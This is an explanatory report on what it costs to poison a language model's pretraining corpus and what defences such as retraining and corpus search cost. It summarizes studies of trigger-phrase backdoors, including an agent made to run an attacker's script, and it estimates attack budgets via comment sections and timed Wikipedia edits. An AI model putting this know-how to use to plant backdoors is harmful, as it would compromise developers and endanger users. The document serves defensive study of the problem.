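# What it costs to defend a pretraining corpus against poisoning

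## The corpus, the threat and the prices used

Data poisoning means planting examples in a machine-learning system's training data so that the finished system behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable because developers first train them on a pretraining corpus taken mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. The corpus usually contains trillions of tokens, the units of text a model reads, which average about four bytes each in English. To defend against poisoning, a developer can train the model again from scratch, keep records of where the text came from, search the corpus for suspicious strings, or test the finished model for hidden behaviour. These defences and the attack itself all cost money.

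### From web page to model

Suppose a baker's website has a page on reviving a sourdough starter. The page can enter a model's training corpus after a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, downloads it. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly publishes snapshots of billions of pages. An extraction program then strips out the menus, adverts and page code and keeps the prose. Next, filters drop pages in unwanted languages, pages from blocklisted sites and pages that a small classifier scores as junk. They reject most of what the crawler saved. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, so if forty other sites have pasted in the baker's instructions, only one version remains, which may not be the original.

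The developer mixes what remains with code, books and scientific papers, and decides how much weight to give each source. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in long sequences, and after every batch the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the correct token slightly more likely. The sourdough page appears once, or a handful of times, in a run that lasts weeks. Post-training then uses far smaller sets of example conversations and feedback to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them.

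The simplest way to poison training data is to publish a web page, or edit one that accepts edits from strangers, before the crawler arrives. An attacker could also tamper with a ready-made dataset that developers download, or with the post-training examples, but both usually require some kind of access. The cost comparison is based on the web route because it requires no such access.

Every stage between the crawler and the tokenizer can also remove poison, usually by accident. The extraction program may discard the poisoned passage, or the classifier may score it as junk. The inclusion probability, written p, is the chance that one attempted injection on a web page ends up in the final training corpus. With an illustrative p of 0.2, an attacker would need about 500 attempts to get 100 poisoned documents into the corpus.

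The four defences act at different points along this route. Provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from and what was done to it. It starts at the crawl and has to continue through every later step, because if the record stops at the filter, nobody can trace a training document back to its page. Searching for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters, happens once the corpus exists. Retraining repeats the pretraining run and everything after it, including post-training. Probing comes last and tests a trained model for hidden behaviour through its outputs or internals.

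A developer will seldom get far with retraining, searching or probing alone. Retraining on the same corpus would reproduce the problem, so the developer needs another way to identify the documents to leave out. Searching the corpus requires a string to look for. Probing might reveal a strange behaviour without showing which of several billion documents caused it.

### A harmless backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to answer in rhyme whenever a user types "marmalade lighthouse". The attacker publishes pages on which that phrase comes just before a passage of verse. Each page that reaches the corpus is a poisoned document, meaning one that an attacker has placed or altered so that training on it changes the model's behaviour. If the attack works, the model answers a question about sourdough in ordinary prose, but answers the same question in rhyme when the phrase is added. The rhyming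 is a backdoor, a behaviour the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, in this case "marmalade lighthouse". If a tester sends 100 prompts containing the phrase and gets verse 87 times, the attack success rate is 87%. The tester should also send prompts without the phrase to check that the model doesn't rhyme all the time, which its developer would quickly notice.

The example would no longer be harmless if the verse were replaced with insecure computer code. Ordinary testing would still be unlikely to catch it, since no ordinary tester would type the phrase.

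Poisoning is easy to confuse with benchmark contamination, partly because developers use the same search tools against both. Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions. Their questions and answers get copied around the web, crawlers collect them, and a model trained on them then scores well on a test it has in effect already seen. This contamination is usually unintentional. Developers measure it with a contamination check, which searches for overlap between a training corpus and a given set of texts, such as benchmark questions.

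Checking for contamination is tractable because the developer has the exact test questions and can search for each one. A developer looking for poison normally doesn't know the trigger, what the planted passages look like, or whether there are any. If a contamination check misses a few copied questions out of a thousand, the score is off by a fraction of a point. But going by experiments so far, a poisoning attack may consist of only a few hundred documents in total, so a search that misses a modest number could leave enough for the attack to work.

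### The reference case

All the calculations assume the same model, which has 70 billion parameters and a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes a token, the corpus is 60 terabytes (TB) of plain text. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, was about this size and was trained on about this much text. The leading laboratories no longer publish the sizes of their best models, so this example is based on an open one.

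Sixty terabytes is roughly the text of 100 million novels. It would fit on a few hard drives and is cheap to store, but it is too much for one person to read. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the corpus holds 15 billion documents, and a person who glanced at one every second without sleeping would need about 475 years to finish. Three hundred poisoned documents of average length would make up one part in 50 million of the corpus.

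### What a GPU-hour costs

The largest costs of defending a corpus come from graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run models. Developers measure their use in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour. Nvidia's H100 dates from 2022 and is no longer the preferred chip, but much of the published data on training costs is in H100-hours, so the H100-hour is the most convenient unit.

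In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median advertised price across 36 listings from 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The rental index covers neoclouds, which are firms that specialize in renting out GPUs, and excludes hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. EconoTimes cautions that the two prices can't be compared directly because they come from different data and different dates. They still work as a low and a high price, and other 2026 readings fall between them. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the H100 at $2.82. The page for Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which also shows the firm's GPU indexes, lists it at $3.10 on 21 November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price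 Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" rental price of $2.95 a week later.

Published rental prices for the newer B200 vary much more. Silicon Data gave $6.94 an hour on 21 November, the implied series gave $9.52 on 28 November, and SemiAnalysis lists $3.68 beside the date April 2026. Some of the difference is due to timing. B200 spot rents were 28% higher in November than in May, according to Silicon Data figures in *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a brief from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. But adding 28% to $3.68 gives only $4.71, so the rest presumably comes from how each publisher calculates its price.

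Index providers calculate GPU rental prices differently. SemiAnalysis uses an average that weights hyperscalers more heavily than marketplaces and neoclouds, discards implausible jumps, and, for the H100 alone, includes surveyed contract prices. The October transaction index gives more weight to high-volume rentals. CF Benchmarks, which administers a competing index, tracks the on-demand price of a single H100 at neoclouds and says that no transparent, rules-based reference price for this capacity is widely established. The firm has an index to promote, but the B200 figures support its claim. 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, reported that S&P Global, which has long published reference prices for oil and gas, entered the market only at the start of December, with 16 daily assessments of four Nvidia chips.

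For arithmetic on a 70-billion-parameter model, the choice of chip matters less than the spread in prices suggests. A B200 can do about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, according to Nvidia's specifications. It costs 2.2 times as much at Silicon Data's prices, so a given amount of computation costs nearly the same on either chip. At the implied prices it costs 3.2 times as much, which makes the H100 cheaper for the same computation, at least on paper.

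### Which way prices are moving

The SemiAnalysis composite price for renting an H100 fell steadily from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then levelled off and was $2.80 in March 2026. The market tightened considerably even though the average stayed flat. On-demand H100s sold out in February 2026 and were still sold out in April, and the middle range of contract prices rose from $1.45–2.00 in December 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April.

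The rise continued into the autumn. The October transaction index had gained 4.6% in 30 days, and B200 rents rose faster than those of older chips. Prices for longer commitments rose less. 钛媒体 reports increases since May of 22% for 12-month B200 contracts and 14% for 24-month ones, which may mean that buyers expect the shortage to ease. It may already be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and the implied price of the B300, which costs more than the B200, fell 5.7% in the last full week of November. A GPU price from late 2026 could be much too high or too low by the following summer.

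The price of using a finished model, by contrast, has fallen sharply. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Silicon Data put the average at $0.65 per million tokens on 21 November, down from $0.79 a week before. Token prices affect the cost of defence because a developer could pay a language model to read the corpus. At $0.65 per million, one pass over 15 trillion tokens would cost $9.75 million. The true cost would probably be lower, because Silicon Data's average includes the higher price of writing text as well as the price of reading it, and a small model would do the job for less.

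### Ordinary servers and storage

Searching text needs memory and disks more than GPUs. The reference machine is a server with 128 virtual processors (vCPUs) and 2 tebibytes (TiB) of memory, and a node-day is one such machine running for one day. Amazon's cloud rents out a machine of exactly this size, the x2idn.32xlarge, which had an on-demand list price in Virginia in 2025 of $13.34 an hour, or about $320 a node-day. Amazon's bulk storage cost $0.023 per gigabyte per month, and its general-purpose solid-state disks, which a fast search needs, cost $0.08. Because these prices are from 2025, they are less reliable than the GPU figures. The errors would have to be large to matter much, since $320 buys fewer than 120 hours on one H100.

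| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one GPU-hour | $2.74 | $3.53 | Completed rentals and median advertised price, October 2026 (EconoTimes) |
| B200, one GPU-hour | $6.94 | $9.52 | Index of 21 November 2026 (Silicon Data); implied price of 28 November (EconoTimes) |
| Language-model use, one million tokens | $0.65 | – | Index of 21 November 2026 (Silicon Data) |
| Server with 128 vCPUs and 2 TiB, one node-day | $320 | – | Amazon list price, 2025, times 24 hours |
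| Bulk storage, 60 TB for a month | $1,380 | – | Amazon list price, 2025, times 60,000 GB |
| Solid-state storage, 60 TB for a month | $4,800 | – | Amazon list price, 2025, times 60,000 GB |

### Money, time and what else the machines could do

A price list gives the marginal cost of a defence, which is the extra money it adds to a project that would go ahead anyway. A million H100-hours costs $2.74 million at the low price and $3.53 million at the high price, excluding wages. Pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model takes several million H100-hours, so the choice between two respectable price indexes can change the total cost by more than the price of most of the other defences.

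The calendar time a job takes depends on how many GPUs the developer has, even when the rental bill is the same. A million GPU-hours takes five days on 8,000 GPUs and six weeks on 1,000, so the developer with 1,000 GPUs has a model out of service, or unreleased, for five weeks longer. Some jobs also don't run faster on more machines, because each step has to wait for the one before.

Another cost is opportunity cost, the value of whatever the developer gives up. A company that owns its GPUs pays little more than the electricity for an extra run, so retraining might look almost free in its accounts. But the run still takes GPUs away from other work, perhaps training the next model or serving paying customers. The rental price is a reasonable estimate of that loss as long as the company could rent replacements at that price. In the spring of 2026, when on-demand H100s were sold out, it might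 not have found any, and the opportunity cost would then have been the value of the project it had to delay.

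## What it costs an attacker to poison a pretraining corpus

An attacker's bill depends on how many poisoned documents the attack needs (n), the chance that an attempt to plant one succeeds (the inclusion probability, p) and the price of each attempt (c). Only a fraction p of attempts reach the corpus, so the attacker has to make about n/p of them, a formula that Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, use to count attempts. Multiplying by the price gives the bill:

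cost = n × c / p

If an attack needs 50 documents, one attempt in ten succeeds and each attempt costs two cents, the attacker can pay $10 for 500 attempts and get enough documents on average, though an unlucky attacker would end up short. For an attack that needs 250 documents, making 2,750 attempts instead of 2,500 would raise the chance of getting enough to roughly 95%, assuming attempts succeed independently.

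The price c covers accounts, internet connections and labour. Generating the text adds little, since a language model can produce a thousand tokens for less than a tenth of a cent at the average price in November 2026. The rest varies so much with the attacker and the target site that c is best left as a variable. The examples below use illustrative, unmeasured prices of $0.001 for an attacker who has automated nearly everything and $1 for one who hasn't.

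### How many documents it takes

The best evidence on n comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

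They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a language model finds text hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text, and the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents showed rises of more than 200. In each run, the backdoor appeared after the model had read about the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much other text it had read. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

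A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, which made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. A plausible explanation is that the trigger phrase is rare in clean text, so training on more clean text does little to make the model unlearn what follows it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned examples.

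This result may not hold for the reference model. Its 70 billion parameters are about five times as many as the largest model in the study had, and its 15 trillion training tokens are 58 times as many. It is also trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, compared with between 10 and 40 in the study. If 250 documents were still enough, they would make up 0.0000028% of the corpus.

The target behaviour was also about as simple as a backdoor can be. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautioned in its announcement that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The gibberish models also did not go through post-training. When Souly and colleagues gave the German-switching model a simple imitation of safety training, the backdoor almost disappeared.

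### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Earlier experiments measured poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters and tested four attacks, each poisoning 0.1% of the data. Three had a measurable effect after post-training. They made the models produce gibberish, repeat a user's private prompt, or favour a chosen product or false fact. The fourth, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, failed because the models never learned to answer such requests coherently, even before safety training. The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

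All these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show whether the attack's success depends on the poison's share of the corpus or on the number of poisoned tokens. A share of 0.001% always meant one million tokens. At 100,000 tokens, a tenth of that, the attack was no longer clearly effective. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens, and worked with 420,000 tokens. The two groups' thresholds are therefore compatible when both are measured in tokens, although one group reported a share and the other a number.

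Some results from Graf and colleagues also suggest that poisoning takes a fixed amount of text rather than a fixed share of the corpus, in this case for a different kind of attack. They trained small models on text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, with the poisoned text at one of three fixed shares of the training data. Their 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, a share of 0.01%, and its preferences shifted by 9.5 percentage points. Their 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000, a share of 0.001%, and its preferences shifted by 11.1 points. (The token counts are calculated from the reported training sizes.) About the same amount of poison had a similar effect when it was ten times more diluted, but the larger model may have learned more from each example.

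The attacker's position looks worse when the poisoned behaviour is more useful to them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer) download and run an attacker's script. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then put them through three stages of clean post-training. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the script on 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger.

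For that figure, Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the malicious command. On a single try the rate was 50.9%, which is still alarming for software that runs commands. The trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which users might supply themselves. They also tested a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. At the same 0.1%, this second trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts, again with 32 tries. That is an average of three training runs, which ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

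Hu and colleagues then reduced the dose for the rare-character trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, the trigger fired on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in the comparable run at full dose. With 50,000 documents, twenty times as many, it fired on 0.8%. They attribute the drop from 1.4% to 0.8% to noise, since they trained only one model at each of the lower doses.

With 250 documents, neither trigger fired in any of Hu and colleagues' five runs. This contradicts Souly and colleagues less directly than it might seem, because Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained only about an eighth as much text as 250 of Souly and colleagues'. The behaviour was also harder to learn and had to persist through much more post-training.

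The clearest way to test whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus would be to put the same number into corpora of different sizes. Hu and colleagues did this with 50,000 documents and the rare-character trigger, but they also changed the size of the model. The trigger fired on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model and corpus, 20.8% for the middle ones and 0.8% for the largest. Neither theory predicts this rise and fall, but each size was run only once, so the differences may be due to chance.

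For the file-path trigger, they report that 250 documents had no effect on the 4-billion-parameter model, but they report no runs between that number and the full dose of about 500,000. The number needed could be almost anywhere in that range.

For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the two theories give very different values of n. If the gibberish attack needs a fixed number of documents, 250 are still enough. If it needs a fixed share of the corpus, a share of 0.001% is 150 million tokens, or 150,000 documents of average length, and a share of 0.1% is 15 million documents. Since cost is proportional to n, poisoning 0.1% of the corpus would cost 60,000 times as much as poisoning 250 documents.

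The evidence suggests that a simple backdoor requires a fixed number of poisoned documents. But these experiments didn't include a 70-billion-parameter model, and a harmful backdoor that survives post-training could require thousands of times more than 250 documents.

### From comment box to corpus

Anthropic argued that attackers' main difficulty had always been getting their text into a training set at all, rather than the number of examples they needed. For instance, an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

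Graf and colleagues estimated p for one common way in, the comment sections of other people's websites. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the chances of getting through each stage between the web page and the corpus:

- **Comments present:** They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4%.
- **Text captured:** When they replaced existing comments in the saved pages with poisoned ones, 71.9% survived the extraction program.
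- **Filters passed:** Of those, 5.5% got through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

Multiplying these gives an inclusion probability of 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Most of the losses after posting happened at the filters, and deduplication made no difference. General rules about things such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of pages, the language filter passed 40.4% of what remained, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of that.

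Ordinary comments survived the filters only slightly more often than the poisoned ones, at 7.2%. The filters were applied to whole pages, and most rejections had nothing to do with the poison. That may be why survival didn't rise significantly when Graf and colleagues had a language model reword comments over several rounds, using the filters' decisions as feedback.

The 0.13% is an estimate from a simulation. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, for ethical reasons, so the figure doesn't account for moderators and anti-spam systems, which would have stopped some comments. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comments, only 23% had forms that let visitors post without an account. If an attacker could use only those, p would fall to about 0.03%. Another developer's filters could be much stricter or looser than Dolma 3's. The test comments were short questions and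 answers in normal English, and filters might remove random gibberish more often.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase several hundred poisoned pages that had already passed the filters. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of them, and passages that taught a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. For attacks meant to unlock harmful answers, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of pages, but the trigger, which the backdoor needs to work, survived in only 6.7%.

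In training experiments, an attacker needs the fewest documents when the poison is gibberish, but rewriting removes nearly all of it. Opinions in fluent English survive rewriting, but they had only a weak effect on the finished model. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning at the three shares shifted preferences by 11 to 19 percentage points after pretraining. Only two or three points remained after fine-tuning on clean conversations.

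Advertisements turned out to be useless to an attacker, even though an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites at once. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it and doesn't run the scripts that load adverts afterwards, so the advertising slots in the saved page are empty. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million of these slots.

Running the scripts didn't help. On 10,000 pages loaded in a full browser, most adverts appeared inside frames that the browser isolates from the surrounding page. About 6% of slots contained readable text, but it was all automatic topic suggestions and stray code, so p is zero and no budget is large enough to poison the corpus this way.

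### What the bill comes to

With n at 250 and p at 0.13%, an attacker needs about 192,000 attempts. They cost $192 at $0.001 each and $192,000 at $1 each.

An "attempt" here includes looking at a page and finding that it has no comments. Only about 6,500 of the 192,000 pages would have any, so an attacker who pays only for comments actually posted would spend about $6.50 at the low price or $6,500 at the high one. The cost rises if an attack depends on the amount of poisoned text and not the number of pages, because the comments are short. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Matching 420,000 tokens would take 8,400 comments in the corpus and about 6.5 million attempts, which would cost $6,500 at the low price and $6.5 million at the high one.

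The next table compares the cost of attacks on a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, using 0.13% for every attack. The rows based on a share use an assumed document length of 1,000 tokens, the average in the reference corpus.

| Basis for n | Documents (n) | Attempts (n/p) | Cost at $0.001 | Cost at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, fixed number (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | 192,000 | $192 | $192,000 |
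| Agent backdoor, 1.4% success, fixed number (Hu and colleagues) | 2,500 | 1.9 million | $1,900 | $1.9 million |
| Agent backdoor at full dose, fixed number (Hu and colleagues) | 500,000 | 385 million | $385,000 | $385 million |
| Gibberish, fixed share of 0.001% (Zhang and colleagues) | 150,000 | 115 million | $115,000 | $115 million |
| Any attack needing a fixed share of 0.1% | 15 million | 11.5 billion | $11.5 million | $11.5 billion |

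The target in the last row is probably impossible to reach through comments at any price. A monthly Common Crawl snapshot holds roughly 2 billion pages, according to *Pravda in the pipeline*, a 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). If an attacker tried every one, about 2.6 million poisoned pages would reach the corpus. At 50 tokens a comment, they would carry 130 million tokens of poison, or less than 0.001% of the reference corpus. An attacker who used several snapshots or wrote longer comments would still fall far short.

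None of these costs includes testing whether the attack works. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days to pretrain on 16 H200s, a newer relative of the H100. That is 1,728 GPU-hours, which would cost $4,700 to $6,100 even at the H100's lower rental price. One test on a small model could therefore cost far more than the cheapest real attack. A full-scale test would require a 70-billion-parameter training run, so most attackers would have to guess n and plant extra documents to be safe.

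### Expired domains and timed edits

The best-known price for poisoning a web dataset is $60, from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). They studied collections of captioned images, including LAION-400M and COYO-700M, whose publishers distributed lists of links instead of the images. Some of the links led to expired domain names, and anyone who bought those names could serve new images to everyone who downloaded the collection later. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M.

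For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images, which works out to 0.15 cents per image. The attacker also had little need to worry about p, because the dataset's list sent every later downloader to the attacker's server. Carlini and colleagues bought a few of these domains, served no poison from them, and logged more than 800 downloads in six months that a real attacker could have tampered with. They looked for signs that someone had already tried this and found none. Several of the datasets have since added hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal when a file has changed.

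The $60 figure doesn't transfer easily to language models, though it often comes up in discussions of them. Common Crawl distributes saved copies of pages, so buying a domain after the crawl doesn't change the text a developer gets.

The second attack in the same paper is more relevant to text. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps any vandalism present when an article is copied. Because Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, an attacker could time an edit to appear shortly before an article was copied. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, but they estimated from 18 months of public edit records that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

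Unlike domain names, edits have no list price. In the formula, a timed edit's inclusion probability is 6.5%, its chance of lasting until the snapshot. That is 50 times the probability for comments. About 3,850 edits would leave 250 poisoned articles, before the developer's filters remove any. Those edits would cost $3.85 or $3,850 at the two example prices. The low figure isn't very believable. Carlini and colleagues expected edit limits and IP address bans to stop anyone from reaching 6.5%, and getting around those obstacles would raise c.

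Zhang and colleagues used the same estimate to argue that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of a pretraining corpus through Wikipedia alone, well above their 0.1% threshold. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data in the corpus they used. In Dolma 3, by Graf and colleagues' figures, it is 0.067% of documents, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. The 4.3% may be a share of tokens rather than documents, which would explain part of the gap. Still, Wikipedia looks like a poor way to poison a fixed percentage of a modern corpus, though a good place to plant a few hundred documents.

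### What has already reached the crawls

Propaganda has reached Common Crawl. DFRLab searched it for pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that uses AI tools to publish enormous amounts of material. DFRLab found 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab believes the network is almost certainly an attempt to influence chatbots, but its audit adds only modest support for that view. The site publishes a sitemap that helps crawlers find every page, but many ordinary publishers do the same to appear in search results. The audit couldn't measure an effect because DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed.

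Forty thousand pages is 160 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. DFRLab cites the 250-document result as grounds for concern, yet those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, and news articles that repeat a political line have no trigger. Graf and colleagues' experiments on company preferences are a closer comparison, and in those the effect mostly faded after fine-tuning.

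DFRLab did find older state media in the model itself. Common Crawl had saved a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, at least 17 times that year. When given the article's first sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. It also completed a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster. So state media can get through a major developer's filters, and the finished model can reproduce it. That isn't evidence of an attack, since RT publishes for human readers and other sites copy its articles. And a model that can continue an article from its opening line won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when somebody asks about the subject.

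Other campaigns left no visible trace. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. The filters may have removed them, or the model may have been trained on them without memorizing them. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, used scripts to load the text on its pages, so the crawler's copies that DFRLab checked didn't contain that text.

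Activists have tried a cruder method with Nepenthes, a program released in 2025 that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages and can fill those pages with babble. Its purpose is openly hostile, whereas the intent behind Pravda is in doubt. Its effect is less certain, because quality filters are designed to remove babble, and babble without a consistent trigger wouldn't teach a model a backdoor.

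## What it costs to retrain a 70B model from scratch

Retraining the reference model from scratch costs roughly $16 million to $31 million in GPU time for pretraining alone. That money is wasted unless the developer first removes the poison from the corpus.

### Counting the arithmetic

Developers measure training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the usual estimate of the total is:

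C = 6 × N × D

When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how its error depends on each layer's inputs and on each parameter. Those two calculations take about 2 FLOP per parameter each, which brings the total to 6. For the reference model:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

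The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to dense Qwen3 models and defines N as the number of active parameters. That definition matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so cost less to train than their size suggests.

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) notes that the actual amount of arithmetic depends on how a developer implements the training. The formula leaves out the arithmetic for comparing each token with the others in its sequence. Some developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. This repeats the forward pass, so the chips perform about 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6.

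### From FLOP to GPU-hours

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that speed the reference run would take 1.77 million GPU-hours, but no real run comes close, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Developers call the share of peak speed that goes into the 6ND arithmetic model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. The number of GPU-hours is then:

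GPU-hours = C / (peak speed × MFU × 3,600)

Meta reported an MFU of 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). At that utilization, training the reference model would take 4.1 million to 4.7 million GPU-hours. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) assumes 400 trillion FLOP a second per GPU, which falls within that range, and a price of $2 per GPU-hour. On those assumptions, the reference run would take 4.4 million GPU-hours and cost $8.8 million.

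Other developers have had much lower utilization. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an Italian model trained on older A100 chips, reports that utilization averaged 21% and peaked at 31%. At 21%, the reference run would take 8.4 million H100-hours. Differences in utilization alone can therefore double the cost, so it is safer to start from the hours that real runs took.

### What comparable runs took

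The best-documented training run of this size produced Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes training it on 15 trillion tokens and estimates the compute at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 7% above the 6ND figure. Comparing tokens within each sequence adds about 0.48 × 10^24 FLOP for a model of Apertus's dimensions, which is enough to account for the difference.

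The main Apertus run used around 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100, so these hours are roughly comparable to H100-hours. That total implies that each GPU averaged about 312 trillion FLOP a second, or 32% of its peak.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also estimate that the model could realistically be trained in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.85 million GPU-hours. This is nearly 50% more than the figure for the main run, which excludes failures, downtime, time spent loading the model's weights and the effects of early performance problems. The 90-day estimate includes overheads and assumes that the production system is already set up. A developer planning to retrain would be in roughly that position, so 90 days is the better planning figure.

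Repeating lost work probably explains only a small part of the gap. The training program saved a checkpoint, a copy from which training can restart, every 250 steps. At the run's full speed of 723 tokens a second per GPU, 250 steps take about 24 minutes, so a crash would lose 12 minutes of training on average. Failures came every few hours. If they came every three hours, lost work would add about 7%, or four days, to the run, while the whole gap is about 29 days. The rest is presumably restarts, slow periods and some allowance for bad luck.

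Early on, a slow file system and a GPU driver bug made the training speed erratic, and a Linux kernel flaw crashed whole machines. The engineers fixed or worked around these problems, and a second run on the same system would benefit from their work.

Meta seems to have lost less time. While training the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It still kept effective training time above 90%, compared with 68% in the Apertus estimate, according to a summary of Meta's paper in *Cost to Train a 70B Parameter LLM From Scratch (2026)* by the GPU rental company Spheron. At 90%, 6 million GPU-hours of training would take 6.7 million GPU-hours in total.

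Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 70B took 7.0 million H100-hours and about 15 trillion tokens, according to the model card in *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers the whole family. Dividing the 6ND estimate of training compute by the reported GPU time gives an average of 25% of peak speed, far below the 38–43% that Meta reported elsewhere. The same calculation gives 33% for the 405B model and 14% for the 8B model. Downtime could explain a few percentage points of the difference, and the hours may also include work that the formula doesn't count, such as training on longer sequences.

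A more efficient run may be possible, judging from an earlier Meta model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that training Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens took 1.72 million A100-hours. Scaled up to 15 trillion tokens and adjusted for the H100's higher peak speed, that is about 4.1 million H100-hours. This conversion assumes that the H100s would be kept as busy as the A100s were, but newer chips are harder to keep busy.

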